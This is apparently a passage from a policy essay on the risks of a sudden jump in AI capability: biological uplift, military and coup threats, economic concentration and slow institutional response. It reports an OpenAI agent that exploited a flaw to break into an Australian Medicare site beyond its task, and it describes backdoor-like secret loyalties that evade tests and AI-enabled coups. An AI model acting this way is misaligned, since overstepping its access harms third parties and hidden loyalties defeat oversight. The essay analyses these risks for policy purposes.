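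Hong and colleagues randomly assigned half the participants to use only the internet. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that usually block dangerous requests. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the three tasks that formed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent).

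With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. They therefore combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have lowered the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it. A fivefold gain would be hard to reconcile with the data.

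The models did seem to help, as participants who had them got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. But the models often recommended the wrong materials, and beginners may not know enough to recognise a bad answer. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because people learn manual techniques better by watching.

These results were much weaker than test scores had suggested. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), written by a researcher who worked on the trial, reports that OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Specialists and skilled forecasters had expected 27 per cent of the people with language models to complete the core sequence, and 12 per cent of those without.

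The trial is good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks, but much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. Participants had access to GPT-5 only for the last two weeks, and they might have done better with more practice using AI.

Newer studies mostly test work on paper or on a computer. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes one in which beginners with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, across eight sets of computer-based tasks. In November, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) described a small trial in which beginners wrote laboratory plans using either Beam, the company's new model, or a rival, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model materially helped beginners. A small sample with one extreme result cannot support so strong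 a conclusion, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models, but there seem to be no published results from a randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models.

### Help with known weapons and with new ones

Before such trials are finished, AI companies have to decide whether to release a model. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could in practice replace the experts whose shortage limits the development of new weapons.

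Anthropic thought Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed the first threshold by April 2026, according to *CB Threat Models*, a set of outside notes on the model. In June Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 remained below the second threshold, CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it again placed its newest model, Mythos 5.1, between the two thresholds, "with some uncertainty", and gave only vetted users direct access to it.

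The second threshold has also changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, it used to concern help for moderately resourced teams with expert support, but now requires a model to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording seems harder to meet, because a model could save an expert team a great deal of time without replacing anyone on it.

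Outsiders have checked these judgements very little. METR's testing of Mythos 5, which Anthropic reports alongside its biological assessment, concerned AI research, not weapons. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examined the CB-2 decision using only public evidence and called for third-party evaluations. Anthropic has good reasons to keep details of dangerous tests private, but it could share them confidentially with vetted outsiders. For now, the public largely has to trust the company's own assessment of the more important threshold.

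Anthropic's CB-1 finding is compatible with Hong and colleagues' trial because it concerns what later models could do for a capable user, while the trial measured how often beginners succeeded.

### Skill, materials and intent

The main objection to fears of AI-assisted biological attacks is that a lack of knowledge hinders attackers less than a lack of practical skill, equipment, materials or a reason to use a weapon that could kill their own supporters. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists. *Finding the right balance against bioterrorism* (Clarke, 1999) recalls that the cult attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas but failed in its attempt to use biological weapons.

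Hong and colleagues' trial supports this objection and may understate it, since participants worked in an equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, likewise counts AI's help as real only if it makes an inexperienced person competent at the physical work.

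*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues instead that models can already guide motivated users. Its evidence is examples of what models can explain. These show a danger from people who can act on the explanations, but the trial shows how far beginners can fall short of a successful experiment even with a good answer.

Lowering one barrier is unsafe even if the others remain. If one would-be attacker in ten could get the materials and one in twenty had the skill, independently of each other, one in 200 would have both. If AI raised the share with the skill to half, one in twenty would have both, a tenfold increase, even though materials were as scarce as before. These numbers are invented, and intent would reduce the total further. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters associated a future trial result of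 fivefold help from AI with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

A capability jump would probably weaken the knowledge barrier first. Better models would make fewer mistakes and might notice the mistakes a beginner makes. The review suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than beginners, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that AI agents can increasingly run specialised design software by themselves, which lets more people use such tools and lets experts try many more designs.

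A jump in AI capability would not make cells grow faster, supply a laboratory or give anyone a motive. Attackers developing something new would still need slow, unreliable experiments, and a narrow jump in coding and mathematics might not make AI much better at biology at first. Automated laboratories could later reduce the need for manual skill, but their owners could check customers and refuse orders. Small expert teams and governments would therefore probably benefit from a jump before untrained individuals did.

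### Why the order of arrival matters

Chan and colleagues warn that the mismatch would be worse if models capable of advanced biology arrived before adequate safeguards against misuse. A jump in AI capability can cause this even if AI and medicine eventually become as good as they would have without it.

Suppose that, at the ordinary pace, AI able to help design a new pathogen would arrive in six years, and vaccine factories, stockpiles and better ventilation would be ready a year earlier. If a jump brought the AI forward to year two but construction took as long as before, society would face the danger for three years without that protection. If the chance of a serious attack were one in a thousand each month, the chance of at least one over those three years would be about 3.5 per cent, even though capability and protection would eventually reach the same levels in both cases.

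AI companies could cover part of this gap by blocking dangerous requests and restricting their strongest models to vetted users. But open-weight models are about four months behind, so these safeguards can delay misuse only for months, while physical defences may take years to build.

Other controls would still work once a comparable open-weight model was available. RAND's August 2026 report proposes nine measures, including limits on access to materials and early detection of misuse, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). The report's lead author, Steph Guerra, says that most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed. She wants tiered access to the biological data most open to misuse, so that legitimate scientists can still use it. Badly designed restrictions on data could also slow vaccine research.

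The report also treats preparedness as a deterrent. A government is less likely to use a biological weapon if it expects the other side to have a vaccine within weeks. Such deterrence would work less well against a group that wanted chaos or did not expect to survive.

Vaccines against possible weapons earn little money, and *Biological threat preparedness through vaccine development and stockpiling*, a review of such programmes, finds that private companies therefore do very little work on them. By contrast, drug companies can sell AI-designed medicines for common diseases, and AI companies can sell the models that design them. Commercial incentives will tend to produce the AI capability before the defence unless governments pay for vaccines and spare factories before there is a market for them.

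## The balance of power between states and within them

A court can restrain a president, and one country can restrain another, as long as the stronger side needs something from the weaker or has something to fear from it. Chan and colleagues argue that such checks work only while no actor is vastly better than the others at both planning and carrying out its plans. A jump in AI capability could undermine these checks by turning a small lead into a very large one. The leader could be a state, or a few people inside a company or government.

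### How a jump stretches a lead

People usually give a lead in AI in months, meaning the time the follower needs to get to where the leader is now. How much progress those months contain depends on the pace:

gap in progress = lead in months × pace of progress (today's pace = 1)

If AI progress ran at ten times today's pace, a four-month lead would equal about 40 months of progress at today's pace, which is longer than the time between the releases of the original GPT-4 and GPT-5. The follower could fall this far behind without slowing down or making a mistake.

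The growth equation that Chan and colleagues use shows how such a gap would open. Suppose two countries have the same number of chips and follow the same accelerating path, one four months behind the other. When the leader fully automates its AI research, its software is less than twice as efficient as the follower's. Seventeen months later, it is about 23 times as efficient as the follower's, so the leader can run about 23 times as many AI researchers of the same quality. If the returns to research effort were below 1, the gap would narrow again.

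Nobody knows how long the real lead would be. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Washington research institute CSIS, says most assessments suggest that China either already has models as good at cyberattacks as the new frontier models or will have them in slightly less than a year. If AI advanced ten times as fast as it does today, that gap could be anywhere from zero to almost ten years of progress at today's rate, and each government would have to guess how large it was.

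A leader with a four-month lead can keep each new capability to itself for only four months, even if the gap in capability widens, although by then it will have something better. To gain lasting power, it must use a capability within that time or stop the follower from catching up.

### What a lead could do in war

In testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Jim Mitre of RAND asked what the government would do if a company announced that its next model could supply the equivalent of a million top programmers (Mitre, 2025, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*). The problems he listed range from sudden "wonder weapons" to instability. The Washington Times (2025) reported that he told the senators artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI at least as good as people at most mental work, might give whoever had it first a wonder weapon and a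 large advantage.

A lead in AI is most likely to matter quickly in cyberattacks, because they require no manufacturing. But cyberattacks have decided very little in war so far. Many experts expected a sweeping cyber offensive when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, but cyberattacks played a modest role. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) points out that a sophisticated attack takes months of planning and thousands of hours of work, so it is hard to have one ready when the army needs it.

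*Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, a RAND paper from July 2026 (Sulmeyer, 2026), gives three reasons why cyber operations have rarely had broad and lasting effects: attackers struggle to predict what an operation will do, they have to work within complicated secrecy rules, and they have too few experts. Sulmeyer expects AI to help mainly with the shortage of experts, which he thinks has been the greatest limit.

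As a hypothetical example, if one cyberattack takes 10,000 hours of skilled work to prepare, a team of 25 people can prepare about five a year and would need almost twenty years to prepare 100. Ten thousand AI workers could do the same million hours of work in a little over four days. Some steps would still take time, such as getting into a network with no internet connection, but a state could prepare attacks on power, ports and communications at the same time instead of choosing between them.

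The other two obstacles would probably take longer to overcome. An AI could rehearse an attack on a copy of the target's network, but only if spies had obtained an accurate plan of it. Secrecy rules depend on law and habit. So a jump could multiply the number of attacks within months without making their combined effect much more predictable, and a commander may not want to start a war that relies on an effect nobody can predict.

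Most other military power takes longer to build. Suppose AI designs a much better missile and an existing factory can make 50 a month from the first day. The leading country would have 200 by the time a country four months behind had an equally good design. Real factories would first need new tools and parts, and crews would have to learn to use the weapon. Software is an exception for drones and sensors that a country already owns, since engineers could update it in days.

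A rival state could also catch up by stealing the model. A model is a large file of numbers, so a country whose spies copied it would save the whole cost of the research. If that country had fewer chips than the leader, it would soon fall behind again, but each further theft would close the gap.

### Reasons to strike early

A country that expects to fall far behind has a reason to act while it still can, because a rival that is growing stronger cannot bind itself not to use its strength later. The political scientist James Fearon, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), described this in the 1990s as a commitment problem.

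Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 points. Each has an even chance of winning a war over it and would lose 20 points by fighting, whoever won, so war now is worth 30 points to either. A jump in AI capability is about to cut one state's chance of winning to one in ten, after which it could expect a settlement worth only about 10 points, so it would do better to fight now. Both would prefer an even split in peace, worth 50 points each, but the state about to pull ahead cannot guarantee that the split would last. If the same shift took ten years, the weaker state would lose about four points a year, much less than it would lose by fighting, and the two could renegotiate as they went. In this example the danger comes from the speed of the change as well as its size.

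History suggests that a government that feared the AI of a nuclear-armed rival would probably start with spying and covert sabotage rather than a military strike. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964 but decided against it. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the United States struck Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, but neither Iraq nor Iran could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Covert sabotage with the Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged around 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges by 2010, delayed the Iranian programme without ending it.

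An accident could look like sabotage. OpenAI took a week to discover that its own agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face. If agents from an American company broke into a Chinese laboratory during a crisis, Chinese officials might have to decide how to respond before the company knew what had happened.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes turning the temptation to sabotage rival AI projects into a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state would hold back from trying to gain sole control of superintelligence because it would expect its rivals to disable its project. Those rivals could start with spying and covert sabotage, then escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centres.

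The argument starts from the claim that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate everyone else, and that no rival would trust it not to. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, lists missile defences, new drones and devastating cyberweapons among the possible weapons. It argues that American promises to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney object that the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could let one of them leap ahead. The lead-stretching example supports their reply on capability, but it doesn't show whether the leader could also escape nuclear retaliation.

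A state that gained a sudden lead in AI would find it extremely hard to develop the ability to disarm a nuclear rival within months. Suppose the rival has 600 nuclear warheads, roughly what outside estimates give China. If a surprise attack destroyed 90 per cent of them and missile defences stopped 90 per cent of the rest, six would still get through. The attacker would have to find submarines and build large numbers of interceptors, and it could not test the whole system in advance. A cyberattack on the systems that carry launch orders might be quicker, but nobody could be sure it would work. A rival that merely suspected such an attack was possible might keep its missiles ready to launch on warning, which would make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

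MAIM also needs a line that states must not cross. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing it at fully autonomous AI research, which they call an "intelligence recursion", because it is the most likely route to dominance and could also end with nobody in control, which would give even the leader's allies reason to object. David Abecassis argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years. The calculation from Chan and colleagues' equation supports them, with about a year of fairly ordinary progress before the fastest phase.

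But the same calculation makes the line hard to police. During that first year, the products a rival could see would not look extraordinary, so its spies would need to find out how the research was done. Automation also increases gradually, as it has at Anthropic, so there would be no clear signal when AI took over the last research task. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues more generally that rivals' progress is harder to observe than MAIM assumes. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence, not MAIM. This is a fair defence of their motives, but it doesn't make the deterrent more effective.

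The next premise, that states can sabotage AI projects, is the best supported. Leading projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that give off too much heat to hide easily underground. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most laboratories is remarkably lax and that the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. A saboteur would only have to stop a programme for four months to cancel a four-month lead. But this vulnerability may not last. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile strikes alone and become dangerously unstable. MAIM therefore discourages states from hardening their AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

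The most difficult question is whether the threat of sabotage would change anyone's mind. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt it, because a state that gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. Suppose winning the race is worth 100 and having no programme is worth nothing. A state with a 10 per cent chance of escaping sabotage gains 10 on average by racing, so it races. If sabotage also did further damage worth 20, through ruined data centres or a wider conflict, the state would lose 8 on average by racing (10 − 0.9 × 20), and it would stop.

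MAIM therefore depends on sabotage doing serious damage, which also makes it dangerous. Milder sabotage can be enough to deter a state if it gives up less by stopping. Hendrycks and Khoja limit the threat to fully automated research, so a state that complied could keep a slower programme and the income from it. They also argue that a state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions to the others.

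Hendrycks and Khoja present MAIM as a way to avoid disaster for some years while states build something easier to verify. They propose open discussion of each step on the escalation ladder, checks on where chips are, and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. Without these measures, MAIM is more convincing as a description of what frightened governments would be tempted to do than as a plan for keeping them calm.

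### Resilience and talks

Other RAND researchers would remove the reason to strike rather than organise the threat of a strike. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) attributes the danger to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. It proposes making the AI ecosystem resilient enough to ride out an attack, much as the superpowers made their nuclear forces able to survive one, so that a rival would gain little by striking first. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr likewise prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience to threats of preventive war.

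MAIM keeps each state safe by leaving its rivals' AI projects vulnerable to sabotage, whereas the rideout strategy makes those projects more resilient. If superintelligence would let one state dominate the rest, this resilience would frighten rivals more. If the first-mover advantage is much smaller than people fear, resilience would calm everyone, and a sabotage campaign could start a war over a small advantage. Governments would have to choose between the two strategies before they knew which of these was true.

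Jackson (2026), in the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, gives a reason to expect a smaller advantage for the leader. He compares competition in AI to a marathon, in which countries accumulate the gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. He argues that in plausible middle scenarios, even a modest advantage in resilience could let a country that was slower to reach advanced AI pull ahead later. This is persuasive if the jump levels off and both countries survive it intact, but much less so if the leader uses its few months ahead to cripple everyone else.

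China and the United States have at least agreed to talk about AI. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and what it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. China's statement called the dialogue the China–U.S. AI Dialogue, The Express Tribune reported. The next exchange was due by November, but as of December only the agreement to talk is firmly on record.

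The incident channel is the more immediately useful part. It would let American officials tell Beijing that a break-in was carried out by runaway agents, if they knew this themselves and Beijing believed them. It would not show either government how far the other had automated its AI research. Chan and colleagues suggest that states also agree to report early signs of an intelligence explosion and fund research on how to verify such agreements. Developing reliable inspection methods could easily take longer than the jump.

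### Taking power from inside

Within a country, the people who would have to carry out an illegal order are a check on the leader who gives it. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. He commanded the army but could not get enough people to act for him. Many soldiers were reluctant to use force, and lawmakers got inside and voted against the decree within about three hours. Yoon withdrew it before morning.

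*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could make a coup possible without the cooperation of many people, even in an established democracy. Military and political leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could build a secret loyalty into its systems that no test would detect and that would take effect only after the army depended on them. A few senior people could also keep the strongest AI to themselves and use its skill at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design to gain power until they could stage a coup.

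A plot that needs fewer helpers is also easier to hide. If each participant has a 1 per cent chance of giving the plan away, independently of the others, a plot of 500 people has less than a 1 per cent chance of staying secret, while a plot of ten has about a 90 per cent chance.

The parts of such a coup would become possible at very different times.

| What the plotters need | Possible within months of a jump? | What would take longer |
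|---|---|---|
| Sole use of the strongest model | Yes, a company has this before every release | Keeping others from building an equal |
| A secret loyalty in the model | Perhaps, if colleagues and tests miss it | Getting an army or ministry to depend on the model |
| Better planning and hacking than their opponents | Yes, if the jump reaches these skills | Physical control of buildings and broadcasters |
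| Office staff who obey every order | Partly, if the plotters already run the office | New laws, contracts and links to old computer systems |
| Soldiers and police who obey every order | No | Building large numbers of capable robots |

Chips would not be the main obstacle to replacing office staff. Epoch AI estimates 7 million AI workers for OpenAI in 2025, more than twice the number of civilians employed by the US federal government. Soldiers would be harder to replace, because no country has a robot army and better AI software cannot build one by itself.

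In the first months of a jump, the head of a government would be much more dangerous than the head of an AI company. A president already commands soldiers and needs only enough of them to obey. AI could read officials' messages to find out who was likely to resist, write orders that looked legal and produce a separate argument for each hesitant general. A company's chief executive could have a better model but would have to win over or blackmail people who controlled weapons. Together, the two would have most of what they needed to seize power. Chan and colleagues draw a similar distinction, mentioning targeted persuasion of key decision-makers as a threat from anyone with secret access to frontier systems and placing the automation of state functions in the longer run.

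Taking power is also easier than keeping it. In the Kapp Putsch of 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and the German government fled, but civil servants refused to cooperate, workers went on strike, and the coup collapsed within days. AI might now do much of the civil servants' work, but it could not yet run the railways, repair power lines or keep hospitals open, so a regime that relied on AI would still need many people. This is the strongest reason to think that a fully automated coup is years away, even if a jump in AI capability happens soon. A coup that uses AI to win over a few people at the right moment could come much sooner.

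### The economic route to concentrated power

Power could also concentrate without anybody breaking the law. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), Jean-Paul Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, describes how this might happen in a long series of steps, each of which looks reasonable at the time. He presents the outcome as unlikely but catastrophic.

Carvalho describes how an "AI black hole" forms. Governments fear foreign rivals and desperately need economic growth, so they exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and copyright, help to finance them and guard their secrets. Eventually the companies and the security services become hard to tell apart. Cheap capital and light regulation then let these companies buy up energy suppliers, chip makers and the firms that sell AI products.

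Customers of AI companies would be in a weak position. Suppose a firm spends $10 million a year on accountants and replaces them with AI for $2 million. Once the accountants are gone, the AI company can raise its price to $9 million and take most of the saving, because hiring them back would be more expensive. It could also refuse to serve a firm, or a whole country, that displeased it, which Carvalho compares to a national strike. It could even secretly supply a worse service, and the customer might never be able to prove it.

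Carvalho recognises that competition would prevent much of this. After DeepSeek released its cheap model in January 2025, he thought it much more likely that advanced AI would be inexpensive everywhere, so that AI companies could not threaten to cut anyone off. A jump makes competition less reliable, because a rival four months behind could be 40 months behind in quality. But keeping a firm's accounts does not get harder as AI improves, so an old model that does it well remains a good substitute. Carvalho expects the AI sector to take profits first from fields such as accounting and clerical work, but fields where customers need the best model, such as computer security or share trading, look more exposed.

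Carvalho's deeper worry is that the rich would stop needing everyone else. European elites gave workers the vote and social benefits partly because workers could riot or bring factories to a halt. If AI and robots did the work, the rich would have little material interest in other people's health or education. He imagines a family that owns a car factory and converts it to make robots, which grow the family's food and clean its house. The government would have no wages or sales left to tax.

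Countries that depend on oil revenue offer a rough comparison, since their governments rely relatively little on their citizens' work. Many are autocracies, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. So the loss of workers' bargaining power does not by itself destroy democracy, but it would be a serious danger where institutions were already weak.

A government can exempt a favoured company from competition law within months, and a jump would give it a strong reason to do so. Large purchases of other companies usually take a year or more. Customers have to reorganise their work around AI before they become dependent on it, and most firms have barely begun. The break between rich and poor requires enormous numbers of capable robots, so it would take many years even after a jump. Carvalho's account is therefore weak as a prediction of the first year after a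 jump, but more useful as a warning that decisions made in that year, such as granting an exemption, could be hard to reverse.

### Safeguards

Most of the proposed safeguards aim to prevent any small group from having sole access to the best AI or using it in secret. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring independent evaluations before a company uses a new system internally, or placing auditors inside AI companies, much as American nuclear regulators station inspectors at power plants. An auditor could check who was using the strongest model and for what. METR's study of Anthropic shows that outsiders can examine a company closely.

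Finding a secret loyalty would be much harder than checking a list of users, because its builder could design it to stay hidden during tests. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that companies audit their systems for such loyalties and give several independent parties access to their best models. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers. If three companies each supplied a third of an army's systems, a hidden loyalty in one company's AI would not be enough to control the whole army. But the army would have to check three systems and make them work together, and officials in a hurry might not want the extra work.

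AI could also refuse to break the law. In the South Korean case, many soldiers declined an order to drag lawmakers out of parliament, and a law-abiding system would have done the same. Chan and colleagues propose requiring this of AI systems and want governments to publish key information about how their own systems are meant to behave. A company could add such a rule in one round of training. Yet the law is often unclear in an emergency, when a president may claim special powers and the courts have not ruled. A leader who controlled the legislature could change the law first, and one who controlled the training could remove the rule. The rule would therefore help more against a sudden, plainly illegal act than against a slow tightening of control.

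Courts, legislatures and citizens could have AI of their own. Chan and colleagues suggest buying AI tools that strengthen the checks between branches of government and giving civil society timely access to systems that can detect and document abuse. Without such access, a parliamentary committee might have to question ministers advised by AI several years ahead of its own. A willing company could arrange access quickly, so this is one of the few protections that could keep up with a jump in capability.

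Carvalho's remedies work more slowly. He would use competition policy to limit control over the economy, not just to protect consumers, and choose some legislators by lot so that money could not decide who won a seat. He also wants advanced countries other than the United States to build their own AI systems. That would make them less dependent on American companies, but rivals would have more projects to watch and might want to sabotage them.

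Safeguards can also become tools for those they are meant to restrain. Chan and colleagues warn that a government with the power to slow AI research could slow it everywhere except at a company it favoured. Limiting how many people can use the strongest model or see what it is doing makes the model harder for a rival state to steal, but it also makes it easier for those few people to misuse it.

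## How quickly institutions can respond

An institution's response time is the total time it takes to notice a problem, decide what to do and carry out the decision, so speeding up one step helps little if another takes much longer. If a government needs three months to notice a problem, a week to decide what to do and a year to do it, deciding instantly would save only one week out of about fifteen months. During a capability jump, the problem would also keep changing while the government worked on it.

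### Noticing: the Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent OpenAI was running internally broke into a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked it to find public figures for spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*. When ordinary requests failed, the agent found a flaw in the site and read internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

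Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delays from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government has since released about the case. OpenAI's security team, which was reviewing billions of agent runs, had documented the break-in by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The team emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, 29 days later, on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where nobody saw it for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and national cyber security officials learned of the break-in nine days after the email.

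The news took 92 days to reach the Prime Minister's office after the break-in, and 83 of those had passed before the government received anything. Better procedures in Canberra could have saved nine days at most. A rule that gave companies three days to report an incident would have saved most of the 29 days between OpenAI recording the incident and emailing the government, but none of the 54 days before that. OpenAI would have had to monitor its agents in real time to shorten that earlier period.

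OpenAI admitted to an Australian inquiry that its initial responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). It has now told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports.

This is one case, and it caused little damage. People notice some attacks at once, such as one that shuts down a hospital's computers. But a jump in AI capability could go unnoticed at first, as the Medicare break-in did, because companies use their newest systems internally before releasing them. Chan and colleagues point out that existing reporting laws either do not adequately cover companies' use of AI in their own research or do not specify what companies have to measure. If AI progress ran at ten times today's pace, a government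 that heard about it 83 days late would have missed as much progress as now takes more than two years.

### Deciding: a meeting and an executive order

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of some of America's largest banks to an urgent private meeting. They wanted to be sure the banks knew about the risk to their computers and were acting on it, according to *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), a memo by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell.

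The decision was quick, but it probably took longer than the dates suggest. Anthropic had already been discussing the model's abilities with the government, so officials knew something about them before 7 April. They also chose one of the easiest responses, since a warning needs no new law or budget and the banks had their own reasons to listen.

The decision to set up reviews of new AI models took longer. President Trump planned to sign an executive order on advanced AI on 21 May but cancelled the event because he disliked the text. He told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China (Fortune, 2026). He signed a version on 2 June (EY, *Trump administration executive action alert*, 2026), 56 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview. Officials met their 1 August deadline to write a framework for the reviews, which were voluntary. But when they were about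 to brief the companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the details, according to Semafor. By then Anthropic had built and assessed a stronger model, Mythos 5.

Some delays exist for good reasons. Forethought gives the example of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead. Partly for this reason, the FDA did not meet to discuss Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine until almost a month after the trial results came out. The notice gives outsiders a chance to prepare, which they would lose if the FDA shortened it much.

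Forethought also imagines the history of the past century running ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Hurrying can also change what people decide. Kennedy's brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, believed that with only 24 hours to decide, they would have taken a course "quite different and filled with far more risks".

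### Carrying out: when AI laws take effect

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Act came into force in August 2024, but its duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as sorting job applicants, were not due to start until 2 August 2026. The technical standards that companies needed were late, so the EU postponed most of these duties to December 2027, and the duties for AI inside products such as medical devices to August 2028. The National Law Review reported that the postponement came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

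American states have moved faster. New York's RAISE Act requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The governor signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. In August 2024, the governor of Illinois signed a law against discrimination by AI in hiring, which took effect in January 2026.

| Step | Started | Finished | Time |
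|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tells Australia about the break-in | 19 June 2026 | 10 September 2026 | 83 days |
| Trump signs the order on model reviews | 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview | 2 June 2026 | 56 days |
| Officials write the review framework | 2 June 2026 | 1 August 2026 | 60 days |
| New York's law takes effect | December 2025 | January 2027 | About 12 months |
| Illinois's hiring law takes effect | August 2024 | January 2026 | About 17 months |
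| The EU's first high-risk duties start | August 2024 | December 2027 | 40 months |

These waits are partly deliberate, because firms need time to test their hiring software against a new rule before they can fairly be punished for breaking it. But the waits are long compared with a jump. Under the growth equation that Chan and colleagues use, AI research reaches more than ten times today's pace about 17 months after it is fully automated. Employers in Illinois had the same amount of time to prepare for one law on hiring.

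### Emergency relief in 2020

Governments can act much faster when they have to. President Trump declared a national emergency over COVID-19 on 13 March 2020. Two weeks later he signed the CARES Act, a relief package worth about $2 trillion. By 15 April, 19 days later, the government had paid about 80 million people by direct deposit.

The US government could pay people quickly in the 2020 pandemic because the tax agency already had the bank details of those who had recently received refunds. It could send up to $1,200 to each eligible adult without asking them to apply. People whose details it lacked had to register online or wait for a cheque, often for weeks. Congress also added a flat $600 a week to unemployment benefits, partly because many states' computer systems were too old to calculate a share of each person's former wage.

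Help took longer to reach people outside the existing systems. Ordinary unemployment insurance does not cover the self-employed, so states had to set up a new programme for them, and some took more than a month to begin paying. Paying quickly also made fraud easier. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, estimated that fraudsters took between $100 billion and $135 billion in unemployment benefits during the pandemic.

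If AI put millions of people out of work, the American government could probably send them money within weeks of deciding to. The decision would be harder than in 2020, when everyone could see that the shops were closed and why, because job losses from AI could be less visible and their cause harder to prove. The 2020 CARES Act gave no payment to adults whose parents claimed them as dependants, including many students. If Congress reused its rules, some of the young people most exposed to AI would get nothing.

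Money is one of the few remedies that governments can deliver in large amounts through an existing system. They have no comparable system for supplying vaccine factories, trained security staff or the means to inspect an AI laboratory.

### When too much arrives at once

Institutions can also become overloaded. Courts, journals, agencies and employers used to receive only as many submissions as people were willing to write. AI makes an application almost effortless to write, but someone still has to read it. Suppose a recruiter has 100 hours to read 300 applications, or 20 minutes for each. If AI helps people send 1,200, the recruiter has five minutes for each, even though the number of suitable candidates may not have changed.

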